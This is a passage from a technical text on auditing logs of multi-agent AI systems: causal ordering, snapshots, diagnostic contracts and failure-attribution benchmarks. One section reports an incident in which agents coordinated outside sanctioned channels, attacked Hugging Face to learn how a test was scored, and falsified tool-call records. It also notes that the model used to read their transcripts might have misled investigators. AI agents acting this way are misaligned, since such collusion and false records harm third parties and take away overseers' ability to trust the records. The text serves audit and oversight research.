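At $s_2$, the sender has (0, 0, 1) and the draft brings (2, 2, 0). Taking the larger value in each position gives (2, 2, 1), and adding one for the sender's own event gives (2, 2, 2). The vectors show that $r_1 \to s_3$, so the reader opened the document before the sender closed the connection. But $r_3$ and $s_1$ are concurrent, because (3, 0, 0) is larger in the first position and (0, 0, 1) is larger in the last. The auditor can arrange the eight events in 28 orders without contradicting any log or message.

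Vector clocks become bulky in large systems. Charron-Bost proved in 1991 that, in general, they need at least one count per module. A more serious limit for an audit is that the vectors reflect only the messages that carry them. Lamport gave the example of a user who issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who issues another request on a different computer. The vectors would show the requests as concurrent, although the call put them in a definite order.

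### Consistent cuts and snapshots

A *cut* takes an initial part of each module's log, as if the module had stopped there. It is *consistent* if it contains everything that happened before each of its events. A cut that contains $s_2$ but not $w_2$ is inconsistent, since the sender would have a draft that nobody had sent. The eight events allow 48 cuts. The 20 consistent ones are the states that the system may have passed through.

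In 1985 Chandy and Lamport published an algorithm for collecting a consistent cut from a system that is still running. It requires channels that deliver every message in the order of sending. Suppose the sender also returns acknowledgments to the reader, so that the three channels form a loop. The algorithm uses a special message called a *marker*:

1. The reader records its own state and sends a marker to the writer before it sends anything else.
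2. When the marker arrives, the writer records its own state and at once sends a marker to the sender. It records the channel from the reader as empty.
3. The sender does the same and sends a marker to the reader.
4. Until that marker arrives, the reader notes every acknowledgment it receives after recording its own state. The sender sent these before recording its own state, so the snapshot counts them as in transit.
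5. Someone collects the three recorded states and the messages in transit.

When a module with several incoming channels receives its first marker, it records its state, then records the messages arriving on each remaining channel until a marker arrives on that channel.

The result is consistent because each channel delivers messages and markers in the order they were sent. If the writer received a text before recording its state, that text was ahead of the marker in the channel. The reader therefore sent the text before the marker, and so before recording its own state. This means every text recorded as received is also recorded as sent.

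The modules record their states at different times, so the system may never have been in the combined state. Chandy and Lamport proved that it could have been, because some permissible order of the same events leads from the state at the start of the snapshot algorithm, through the recorded state, to the state at the end. A snapshot is therefore reliable for conditions that stay true once they become true, such as deadlock or a confidential document having reached an outsider. It can miss a temporary condition, such as a document and a connection being open at the same time, or show one that never occurred.

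### Possible and definite violations

Cooper and Marzullo (1991) considered every order of events that fits the logs, and said that a temporary condition *possibly* occurred if at least one of those orders passes through a state where it holds, and *definitely* occurred if all of them do. If an unsafe state possibly but not definitely occurred, the correct verdict is "unknown".

In the mail job, the system possibly broke the company's second rule, but not definitely. The order $r_1, s_1, r_2, w_1, w_2, s_2, r_3, s_3$ breaks the rule because the sender opens the connection while the document is still open. The order $r_1, r_2, r_3, w_1, w_2, s_1, s_2, s_3$ keeps it because the reader closes the document before the sender opens the connection. The periods overlap in 22 of the 28 orders, but the probability of a violation is not necessarily 22 in 28, because the logs give no reason to think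 the orders are equally likely. A program that merges the logs by timestamp would show only one order, so the auditor's verdict would depend on the clocks.

One more message can remove the uncertainty about the overlap. Suppose the sender acknowledges the draft while its connection is still open, and the reader closes the document only after the acknowledgment arrives. The closing event now has the vector (4, 2, 3), which is at least as large as $s_1$'s vector in every position, so the connection opened before the document closed. The document had also opened before the connection closed, so the two definitely overlapped, regardless of the clock readings.

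For two periods $I$ and $J$, each with a recorded start and end, the tests are

$$\text{possibly:}\quad \mathrm{end}(I) \not\to \mathrm{start}(J) \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{end}(J) \not\to \mathrm{start}(I)$$

$$\text{definitely:}\quad \mathrm{start}(I) \to \mathrm{end}(J) \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{start}(J) \to \mathrm{end}(I)$$

### The cost of checking every order

Cooper and Marzullo's method searches the consistent cuts, which can be very numerous. If ten modules each record 100 events and exchange no messages, there are about $10^{20}$ consistent cuts.

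No fast method is likely to work for every condition. Suppose each module switches a single bit from 0 to 1 once, and the modules exchange no messages. Every combination of bits is then a consistent cut. A logical formula about the bits possibly held if some combination satisfies it, and deciding whether one does is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The difficulty comes from the formula, since each log has only one entry.

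Garg and Waldecker (1994) found an efficient method for conditions that consist of one local condition per module, all holding at once, such as "document open" and "connection open":

1. For each module, list the periods in which its local condition held.
2. Compare the earliest remaining period on each list with the others.
3. If one period's end happened before another's start, delete the earlier one. It can't overlap with any later period on the other list either.
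4. Stop when the periods at the head of the lists can all overlap, in which case the condition possibly occurred, or when a list is empty, in which case it did not.

For $n$ modules with at most $m$ periods each, this takes on the order of $n^2m$ comparisons. With 1,200 modules and 1,000 periods each, that is about 1.4 billion, a small job for an ordinary computer. The number of cuts could have more than 3,600 digits. Garg and Waldecker later also published an efficient method for the "definitely" question.

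Auditors can break some other conditions into parts of this kind. In the earlier example of two services that must use the same policy version, a mismatch means either that the first has version 0 and the second version 1, or the reverse. A mismatch possibly occurred if either case possibly occurred. However, checking each case separately can miss a mismatch that definitely occurred. If both services switch from version 0 to version 1 without exchanging messages, one must switch first, so a mismatch definitely occurs, but neither case occurs in every possible order. The number of cases can also grow quickly. Checking whether an odd number of ten modules have the value 1 requires 512 cases.

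Many tools for checking AI systems start from a single ordered sequence of events. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label the events in a log and an ordinary program to check the labels against temporal logic rules, such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed". This method detected more violations than asking a language model to judge the log directly, because such judges became less accurate when the relevant events were far apart or there were many rules. But if the payment service and the warehouse keep separate logs, and no message connects the payment to the shipment, the program's verdict depends on how someone merged the logs.

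### What agent systems record

Few agent systems use vector clocks. Engineers more often use *distributed tracing*, which they developed for websites where one request passes through many programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for these traces, gives each operation its own identifier, the identifier of the operation that started it, and a trace identifier shared by all operations in the request. Its conventions also cover calls to language models, agents and tools. Tool receipts and version numbers for shared memory can also help reconstruct a run.

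| Record | What an auditor can reconstruct | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trace identifier | which entries in different logs belong to one run | the order of those entries |
| Parent-child link between calls | which call started which, and that the parent call began first | the order of child calls that ran side by side |
| Receipt from a tool | whether the tool received a call and what it returned | whether the agent used the result |
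| Version number in shared memory | which write each read depended on | the order of several reads of one version |

The last three supply happened-before links: from a parent call's start to its child's start, from a call to its receipt, and from a write to the reads that returned it. In the mail system, version 7 of the address book might list a recipient as a colleague, and version 8 as an outsider. If the sender's log records a read of version 7, that read did not return the correction, even if the read's timestamp is later than the update's. Without the version number, the auditor would have to rely on the clocks. A receipt is useful only if the agent can't forge it.

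Tracing works only for channels engineers know about. If one agent leaves a note in a storage area and another finds it, each agent's trace may look complete even though nothing connects the two traces.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done.

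At first, investigators at the two companies did not know that they were studying the same event. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI began investigating unusual activity in its own research systems on 19 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. These shared details linked the two companies' records, as a common trace identifier would have.

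METR worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembly, the entries came to roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions.

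To reconstruct what the agents did as a group, the investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A message must be written before it is read, so a chain of writes and reads shows how an idea could have spread even if the timestamps are wrong. On 11 July, for example, one agent posted a discovery about Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the result. A third saw this, dropped its own project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Such chains also revealed a hierarchy, since 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

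METR estimated the missing times from moments when a tool's output showed the real time, and spaced the steps in between evenly. To test the method, the investigators withheld about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the rest. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so each withheld time usually had others close by. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be hours off, and the largest error in the test was about nine hours.

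Errors of a few seconds hardly affect a graph of messages per hour, and the count of 700 participants does not depend on exact times. Such errors matter more for claims about who did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool-call record before another agent made the technique widely known, but METR acknowledges that inaccurate timestamps may have created this impression. One falsification appeared to predate the message board, but METR considers that timing a mistake. An order inferred from timestamps is possible but not certain unless a message connects the events.

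The two published timelines also appear to disagree about when the message board began. METR says it began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, while OpenAI lists the first write at 16:01. They may be dating different events. METR reports that the agent that started the board had learned to create entries seven hours before it used one as a message, so its earliest entries would date from about 16:00. The timelines match closely elsewhere. Both have an agent finding exposed Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, though METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI fourteen. The timelines are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation.

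METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main board. To check this larger set, METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages, identified only the likely agent for another 6, and could not trace the last.

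Two of those six messages came from the same agent, whose container, the isolated environment it ran in, had been reset. The reset returned the agent's memory and transcript to an earlier point but left its messages on the board, and the agent later reasoned about messages it did not remember sending. The surviving records form an inconsistent cut, meaning that they include messages other agents could read but no transcript of anyone writing them.

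The kind of record also affected what investigators could conclude about motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's account, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. Written reasoning is better evidence of a motive than a server log, but METR read only a small part of the agents' reasoning directly. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one draft graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not rule out that it had also misled the investigators deliberately.

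Some questions remain open because the records may be wrong or incomplete. More than 7% of the transcripts contain falsified tool-call records. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but a more ambitious one might have left no trace in the transcript. METR does not know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, though it suspects an outside process ended them. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. METR believes these channels carried a small minority of the communication, but each unrecorded exchange is a missing happened-before link, so two actions that look unrelated in the transcripts may have been connected.

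## Reaching a verdict when records are missing

Even after an auditor has recovered as much of a run as possible, some records will usually be missing, and the auditor needs a way to decide what the remaining ones prove. Han (2026) shows in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* that a system can reach the right answer even when its modules didn't work properly, so a correct result isn't enough to show that they did. The paper also sets out which records would establish that a system broke a particular rule.

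### A right answer despite a broken rule

In Han's main example, a team of language-model agents has to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Source agents pass on reports, an admission step decides which reports count, and an aggregator weighs them. Two independent reports, each with a weight of 2, support BETA. Two others, each with a weight of 3, support DELTA, but both copy one wire story, and the admission rule is to count such copies once. Under the rule, BETA wins by 4 to 3.

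In one run, the admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The system still answered BETA because the aggregator's instructions happened to repeat the rule. The aggregator's recorded reasoning shows that it merged the two copies.

An auditor who examined only failed runs would miss this one. The public transcript would not reveal the fault either, since a run with a working admission step could have produced the same transcript. The auditor can tell the two cases apart only from the admission step's log. The fault matters because an aggregator without that line in its instructions might have accepted the total it received.

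### Diagnostic contracts

Han writes a *diagnostic contract* for each rule, which specifies what an auditor must have to reach a verdict. This differs from the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier, which limit what a module may do. The first part of a diagnostic contract is the *violation predicate*, written here as $b(w)$, which is 1 if run $w$ breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The second part lists the records that can establish a violation, the relevant facts about the task, and the conditions under which the records count as complete. If two systems keep their logs in different formats, an auditor may be able to reach a verdict for only one of them, but the verdict means the same for both.

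Han writes contracts for four kinds of rule about how agents share information.

| Rule | Violation | Record that can establish it | Similar case that is not a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | an agent's input lacks information it needs | the input that the agent actually received | the missing information was irrelevant to the decision |
| Admission | the system accepts or weighs a report against its rules | the admission decision and the origin of each report | the system correctly rejects or merges suspicious reports |
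| State | shared memory loses or overwrites an accepted item, or keeps an outdated one | the memory before and after the update | the change affects an item that the task does not use |
| Action | the system does not turn a correct decision into a valid action | the submitted action and its receipt | the decision itself was wrong |

A record counts as evidence only if it concerns the operation in question. A public transcript does not show what input a particular agent received, and a list of installed tools does not show that an agent could use one of them in this run. A missing record is also not evidence that nothing happened. If nobody logged the aggregator's input, the logs cannot show that a report was missing from it. Such gaps are common in practice. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. One of them often had to work out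 by hand whether the agents had done what they planned, because the logs did not record it.

Let $E$ be the available evidence, and $W(E)$ the set of possible runs that fit all of it. The verdict is

$$d(E) = \begin{cases} \text{supported} & \text{if } b(w)=1 \text{ for every } w \in W(E)\\ \text{ruled out} & \text{if } b(w)=0 \text{ for every } w \in W(E)\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

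An auditor reaches a verdict by applying the indistinguishability test to the records of a single run. In the wire-story example, a complete admission log that shows both copies counted separately supports a violation, and one that shows them merged rules it out. With only the transcript, the verdict is unknown. If the records are true and the list of possible runs includes the actual one, the actual run is in $W(E)$, so a verdict of "supported" or "ruled out" is correct. Han takes the three verdicts from earlier work on runtime verification and does not claim the theory as new.

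### Why deletion cannot reverse a verdict

Suppose that some records disappear, leaving the evidence $E'$. Every run that fits all the original records also fits the remaining ones, so

$$W(E) \subseteq W(E')$$

If every run in $W(E')$ breaks the rule, so does every run in the smaller set $W(E)$, and the verdict on the full records is also "supported". The same argument applies to "ruled out". So $d(E')$ is either $d(E)$ or "unknown". Losing records can change a verdict to "unknown", but it cannot turn "supported" into "ruled out", or the reverse.

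A second result concerns irrelevant records. Suppose a small part of the evidence, $F$, is enough for a definite verdict. Han calls $F$ a *witness*. Removing any records outside $F$ leaves a set $E'$ that still contains $F$. By the first result, $d(F)$ must be either $d(E')$ or "unknown". Since $d(F)$ is definite, it equals $d(E')$. In the wire-story example, deleting the delivery records of unrelated reports should not change the verdict.

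The proof depends on four conditions:

- The auditor must not treat a missing record as proof of absence. In the mail system with delivery receipts, a receipt that follows a confidential document establishes a breach. If someone deletes the receipt and the auditor still believes that the log lists every receipt, the log appears to prove that the mail stayed inside the company, and the verdict flips. The claim that the log is complete has to be withdrawn along with the receipt.
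- The remaining records must stay as they were. The proof covers deletion, but not replacement. If an agent has falsified a tool-call record, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, substituting the true record can reverse the verdict.
- The records must not contradict one another. If no possible run fits them, $W(E)$ is empty, and both "every run breaks the rule" and "no run breaks the rule" are trivially true. Han's procedure checks for contradictions first and, if it finds any, reports an invalid measurement instead of a verdict.
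- The rule and the list of possible runs must stay the same. An auditor who makes up for a lost log by assuming that the mail server was blocking outside addresses has removed runs from the list, which can reverse a verdict.

### Replaying a run with one rule broken

To find out whether a correct answer reveals anything about the rules, Han needed runs in which it was certain whether a rule had been broken. Running the whole system again with a broken rule would not isolate the effect, because the language models would write different reports the second time. Han therefore used the following procedure:

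1. Run the system and save everything up to the step where the rule applies.
2. Continue from that point three times: with the rule unchanged, with it broken, and with it broken and then restored.
3. Check that the three versions share the same history and that the changes took effect.
4. Record whether the system broke the rule and, separately, whether its answer was correct.

In one of the two types of task, the agents weighed reports, as in the wire-story example. In the other, they identified one of 24 candidates from reports about its colour, shape and mark. Han reserved 72 challenges for the main test, 18 for each kind of rule, and ran each challenge on four frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, LangGraph, CAMEL and MetaGPT). This gave 288 saved histories, each with three continuations.

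A program that applied the contracts found the violation in all 288 broken runs and reported none in the other 576. This result confirms that the program works as intended, but it does not show that violations are easy to find, because the program read log entries that the benchmark had written for it.

Whether the answer was correct depended on which kind of rule was broken. Every run with a broken routing, state or action rule failed, because these changes left the system no way to reach the right answer. Of the 72 runs with a broken admission rule, 43 still gave the right answer. This figure is probably too low, because 24 of the 29 failures reached a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) before producing an answer. When Han repeated the runs with a much higher limit, 58 of the 72 gave the right answer. In separate problems about allocating tasks to agents, 28 of 137 broken runs still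 found the best allocation.

Han designed these tasks so that the agents received misleading reports, and some aggregators had instructions that let them correct the error. The results therefore show that a broken rule can coexist with a right answer, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

### How well a language model diagnoses the violations

Han next used a language model to identify which rules each of the 288 broken runs had violated. The prompt described the four kinds of rule but didn't explain what evidence would be sufficient. The model identified the broken rule in 76 runs (26.4%) when given only the agents' public statements and the final action, and in 182 (63.2%) when also given the frameworks' internal records.

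Almost all the violations that the model found from public outputs were failed actions, because those outputs show when the system rejects an action. With the internal records, the model found every routing violation but still missed most of the admission and state violations. Of 64 cases that resembled a violation but lacked a necessary condition, it wrongly flagged only two from the public outputs and one from the internal records, so it was not just reacting to suspicious wording.

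These results do not show whether the model missed violations because it lacked records or because it misread them. Han therefore prepared 384 cases, half with a violation and half without, using only records that the contracts rely on. Each case had four versions. One was complete, one lacked some irrelevant records, and two lacked decisive records. The correct verdict for those last two was "unknown". The model received the cases with three different prompts.

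| | Generic prompt | Prompt with contracts | Prompt with contracts and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable outputs | 1,536 of 1,536 | 1,199 of 1,536 | 1,031 of 1,536 |
| Definite verdict when "unknown" was correct | 576 of 768 | 53 of 533 | 8 of 435 |
| Verdict reversed after a deletion | 138 of 1,152 | 0 of 748 | 0 of 561 |
| Verdict unchanged after irrelevant deletions | 259 of 384 | 287 of 287 | 227 of 228 |

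With complete records, the model using the generic prompt found all 192 violations and raised no false alarms in the other 192 cases. But when decisive records were missing, it gave a definite verdict in 75% of the cases where none was justified. A company that tested such an auditor only on complete logs would not discover this problem.

Stating the contracts in the prompt seems to have removed most of the errors, but many outputs were unusable. Han allowed the model 4,096 tokens for the prompt with contracts and 8,192 for the one with examples, but 65,536 for the generic prompt. Both contract prompts fell short of the completion rate Han had set in advance for interpreting the results, so the official verdict on this part of the study is "inconclusive".

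The missing outputs could hide many errors. Han writes that they were concentrated in cases where a violation was supported, but in the published totals, 235 of the 337 missing outputs for the first contract prompt come from versions where "unknown" was correct. Both can be true if Han means the verdict before the deletion. Even if the model had given an unjustified verdict in all 235, its error rate would have been 288 of 768, or 37.5%, half the rate for the generic prompt. The contract prompt's advantage in handling irrelevant deletions is less secure. If every missing pair had been an error, the model would have kept its verdict in 75% of pairs, compared with 67% for the generic prompt.

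### Testing the contracts on other systems

Han had written the benchmark's rules, so the next test used systems that other people had built. Han accepted a mechanism only if the system's own code already applied one of the four kinds of rule and recorded the evidence the contract required. Four mechanisms qualified: message delivery and memory in MetaGPT, tool calls in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and citations in Co-STORM, in which language-model agents hold a conversation that a person can join. Han rejected several other candidates, including an approval gate that authorises actions but does not decide which evidence to accept. The contracts identified the violation in all 37 broken runs and reported none in the 74 controls.

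The language model did less well outside the benchmark. Using the prompt with contracts, it correctly answered "unknown" in all 28 Co-STORM pairs where Han had removed the decisive record. But when Han removed only irrelevant records, the model kept its verdict in 13 of 28 pairs, compared with all 287 usable pairs from the benchmark. The program that applied the contracts kept its verdict in all 28 Co-STORM pairs.

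The size of the drop is uncertain because the 28 pairs come from only ten tasks, and those tasks differ from the ones in the benchmark. All the language-model diagnosers also used versions of one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Even so, an organisation that plans to use a language model as an auditor would need to test the model on its own logs. One simple test is to delete a few irrelevant entries and see whether the verdict changes.

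### Naming the agent and the step

Most work on faults in language-model agents has a different aim, called *failure attribution*. The analyst starts with a run known to have failed and identifies the agent and step responsible, as AgentSoV does with its statistical model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which a method identifies exactly this step, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it identifies the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may act many times in a run.

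Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, established this task with 184 failed runs. It records each agent's outputs, but not the instructions and messages the agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21% of these runs. They built a fuller benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent. It records each step's inputs and outputs, the tool logs and the system's design, and lets the analyst rerun the system from a chosen step.

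Chen and colleagues then tested the same method with different amounts of information. With outputs only, it identified the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. Full records raised these figures to 65.9% and 30.3%. The paper describes the improvement in step accuracy as 76%, but this is a relative gain, and the absolute gain is about 13 percentage points. Replaying parts of the run raised step accuracy only slightly further, to 33.3%. In all these tests, the method also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with full records was 26.1%.

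Late errors are also easier to locate than early ones. In Magentic-One, the system in which one agent directs the others, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late error often produces an obvious contradiction.

*Verifying the Verifiers* compares three levels of access on software tasks: reading the text of a run, inspecting its files, and executing code in an isolated copy of the environment. The best combination of model and access agreed with human labels almost as closely as humans agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929). Executing code helped some models more than others, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to bad task design.

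*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the analyst more guidance. A language model first writes checks specific to the run, using the tools' specifications, the steps so far and any written policy. In one run, for example, a shop's agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a check recounted them from the tool's response. Each failed check goes into a log with its evidence, and a language model uses this log to choose the step.

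On customer-service tasks, this raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. Step accuracy was 36.4% for Magentic-One and 82.5% for a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, but half of the cloud runs had three steps or fewer, so there was little to search. Barke and colleagues also found that a real violation can mislead the analyst. In one run, the directing agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The log highlighted a safety filter that blocked the system at step 51, but the earlier error had led to that block.

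More recent methods have improved on these figures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% agent accuracy and 50.0% step accuracy. Filtering out irrelevant details of the run added 8.1 points to its step accuracy. Such details evidently make language models less accurate here, as they did in Han's Co-STORM test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but step accuracy is still well below agent accuracy for every method in its comparison.

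### Classifying the kind of failure

Other methods identify what went wrong without naming a step. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) created MAST, the best-known classification of these failures. They derived 14 kinds of failure from a close study of 150 runs, then applied the classification to more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

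*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds information about how the agents communicate. Its system, MAScope, works out whether the agents form a chain, report to a central agent, talk as equals or share a pool of messages. It then prompts a language model with the failures common in that arrangement. In one example, a reviewer asks for tests of interrupted file transfers, a tester writes tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepts them. Each message looks reasonable by itself, and the failure shows only when someone compares the tests with the original request.

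The score for this task is macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. For each of the 14 kinds of failure, it combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the method finds, and then it averages the results. MAScope doubled a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.346. For a larger model, information about the true arrangement raised the score only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because a stronger model can infer more of the arrangement from the messages.

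The results in the table come from different runs and models, so they show what each method can do with the information available to it but cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it receives | What it names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When prompts | agents' outputs | agent and step | agent 51–54%, step 12.5–13.5% |
| TraceElephant, full records | inputs, outputs, tool logs, system design | agent and step | agent 65.9%, step 30.3% |
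| TraceElephant with replay | the same, plus the ability to rerun steps | agent and step | agent 66.7%, step 33.3% |
| AgentRx | full run, tool specifications, any written policy | agent, step and cause | step 36.4–82.5% |
| MAST prompt, as tested by Liu, Zhang and colleagues | full run | kinds of failure | macro-F1 of 0.131 (small model) or 0.363 (larger model) |
| MAScope | full run, communication pattern, typical failures | kinds of failure | macro-F1 of 0.346 (small model) |

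### Why a culprit is not a violation

Failure attribution begins with a failed run, so it cannot find the 43 admission violations that left the answer correct. It also usually requires the analyst to name the source of the failure, even though the right verdict is "unknown" when the records fit two different sources. Most of these benchmarks count only one named step as correct, though AgentRx allows the answer "inconclusive". A developer could not reliably diagnose 21% of Who&When runs from the outputs, and on those runs a method that always names a step may score well by guessing.

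The choice of culprit also depends on a convention about responsibility. In the earlier case, the writer dropped the label and the sender mailed the confidential draft to an outsider. If blame falls on the earliest error that led to the failure, the writer is responsible. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later agent had the job of catching the error, they blame that agent. Under this convention, the sender is responsible if its duties included querying unlabelled drafts. Under either convention, an auditor can establish from the document's label and the delivery record that a confidential document reached an outsider.

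Such differences affect real benchmarks. In one run from Who&When, the label marks an early failure by a web-browsing agent. Barke and colleagues found that the directing agent recovered from that failure by turning to a different agent, and that the run became unrecoverable only when an agent later invented a file path, so they labelled the later step. A method that chose the early step would be marked correct on Who&When but wrong on Barke and colleagues' benchmark.

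Shared guidelines can make people's judgements more consistent. AgentRx's annotators reached a kappa of 0.89, while TraceElephant's initially scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a similar scale. Close agreement shows that people can apply a convention reliably, but the convention may still not suit a company that needs to decide what to repair.

Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by inserting the fault deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) does this in 12,326 runs, each of which repeats a successful run exactly up to the point where the researchers introduce a failure, so they know which step is at fault. But an auditor may not be able to prove this from the logs. In Han's experiment, the same broken rule led to a verdict of "supported" or "unknown" depending on which records the auditor had.

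The component that violates a rule may not be the one that caused the failure. In the AgentRx example, the safety filter did block the system, but the cause of the failure came earlier. An agent can also ruin a run without breaking any of Han's four kinds of rule, by reasoning badly from complete and correctly delivered information. A developer who wants to improve the system may need to find that agent, but an auditor who has to certify that the system followed its rules does not.

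The two tasks also need different records. Han applied the contracts to 156 multi-agent runs from TraceElephant. Although TraceElephant's records are unusually full, none of the runs contained enough evidence to support a finding of a violation. The verdict was "unknown" for 147 runs, and for the other 9 the records ruled out only a narrow kind of routing failure. To reach a definite verdict on such a system, an auditor has to set up logging of its admission decisions and memory updates before the run starts.

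## Whether local explanations fit into one account

Auditors often need to explain how a system behaves in general, as well as judge single runs. Most of these explanations are local, covering one pair of modules, one kind of input or one region of a neural network. An auditor can check whether two local explanations agree where they overlap. But even if every overlapping pair agrees, there may be no explanation of the whole system that agrees with all the local ones.

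### Three tables with no common source

Let A, B and C be yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of three services has loaded a new access policy. Three auditors each compare two of the services and record how often each combination occurs.

| Services compared | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B and C | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A and C | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

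The tables agree wherever they overlap, because each variable is "yes" half the time in both tables that include it. Yet no joint distribution of A, B and C can produce all three. If A equals B and B equals C in a run, then A equals C, which the table for A and C rules out. Every run therefore contradicts at least one table. The shares of runs contradicting each table add up to at least 100%, so at least one table must be wrong in at least a third of runs.

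Any two of the tables do have a joint distribution, so an auditor who checks the tables in pairs will find nothing wrong. For instance, the A–B and B–C tables are both correct if all three services always have the same policy. Such tables could arise if the auditors sampled different runs and someone changed the configuration in between.

Tables can also be consistent with more than one account of the full behaviour. In the earlier example, where a run is unsafe if an odd number of modules have a 1, the pairwise tables for three modules are the same whether every run is safe or every run is unsafe.

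Mathematicians study both problems with *sheaves*. *Local data* are the records for one region, such as a table for A and B. *Restriction* keeps only the part about a smaller region, so restricting the A–B table to B leaves "yes half the time". Local data are compatible if their restrictions match on every overlap, and *gluing* them means finding global data that restrict to each one. A system of local data is a sheaf if every compatible collection glues in exactly one way. Probability tables do not form a sheaf, because compatible tables can glue in no way or in several.

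### Explanations as simpler machines

Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, asks whether explanations of a machine can be glued into one account. The machine has a set of states, and each input makes it produce an output and move to its next state. A *judge* translates raw inputs and outputs into terms a person can interpret. For the mail system, a judge might translate the full text of a document into "confidential" or "ordinary", and an address into "colleague" or "outsider".

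An explanation is a simpler machine that works with the translated terms, together with labels that match the system's states to its own. Suppose the system is in state $s$, receives input $i$, produces output $o$ and moves to $s'$. The explanation must then satisfy

$$\alpha'\big(\psi_b(s),\, j_I(i)\big) = \big(\psi_a(s'),\, j_O(o)\big)$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the simpler machine's rule for each step, and $j_I$ and $j_O$ are the judge's translations of inputs and outputs. The labels $\psi_b$ and $\psi_a$ apply to states before and after a step. In words, translating the input and running the simpler machine must give the same result as running the system and translating what it does.

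Wang treats two explanations as the same, or *behaviourally equivalent*, if they predict the same outputs from every state they cover, for every sequence of translated inputs. Two global explanations that are equivalent on every region are therefore equivalent everywhere, because every state belongs to some region and the two explanations make the same predictions there. This means the local parts determine the global explanation, if one exists.

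The result can fail if auditors test each region only with its own inputs. In one of Wang's examples, a machine accepts inputs $a$ and $b$, which belong to different regions. Two explanations can agree on every sequence of $a$s and every sequence of $b$s but disagree about an $a$ followed by a $b$. Similarly, an auditor who tests a mail assistant on confidential documents in one session and ordinary ones in another will not learn what happens when one kind follows the other.

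### A machine whose explanations do not glue

Local explanations can be compatible without having any global explanation. Wang demonstrates this with a machine that has four states and two inputs.

| State | On input $a$ | On input $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | output 0, stay in $s_0$ | output 0, go to $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | output 1, stay in $s_1$ | output 1, stay in $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | output 1, go to $s_1$ | output 1, go to $s_1$ |
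| $s_3$ | output 1, stay in $s_3$ | output 1, go to $s_2$ |

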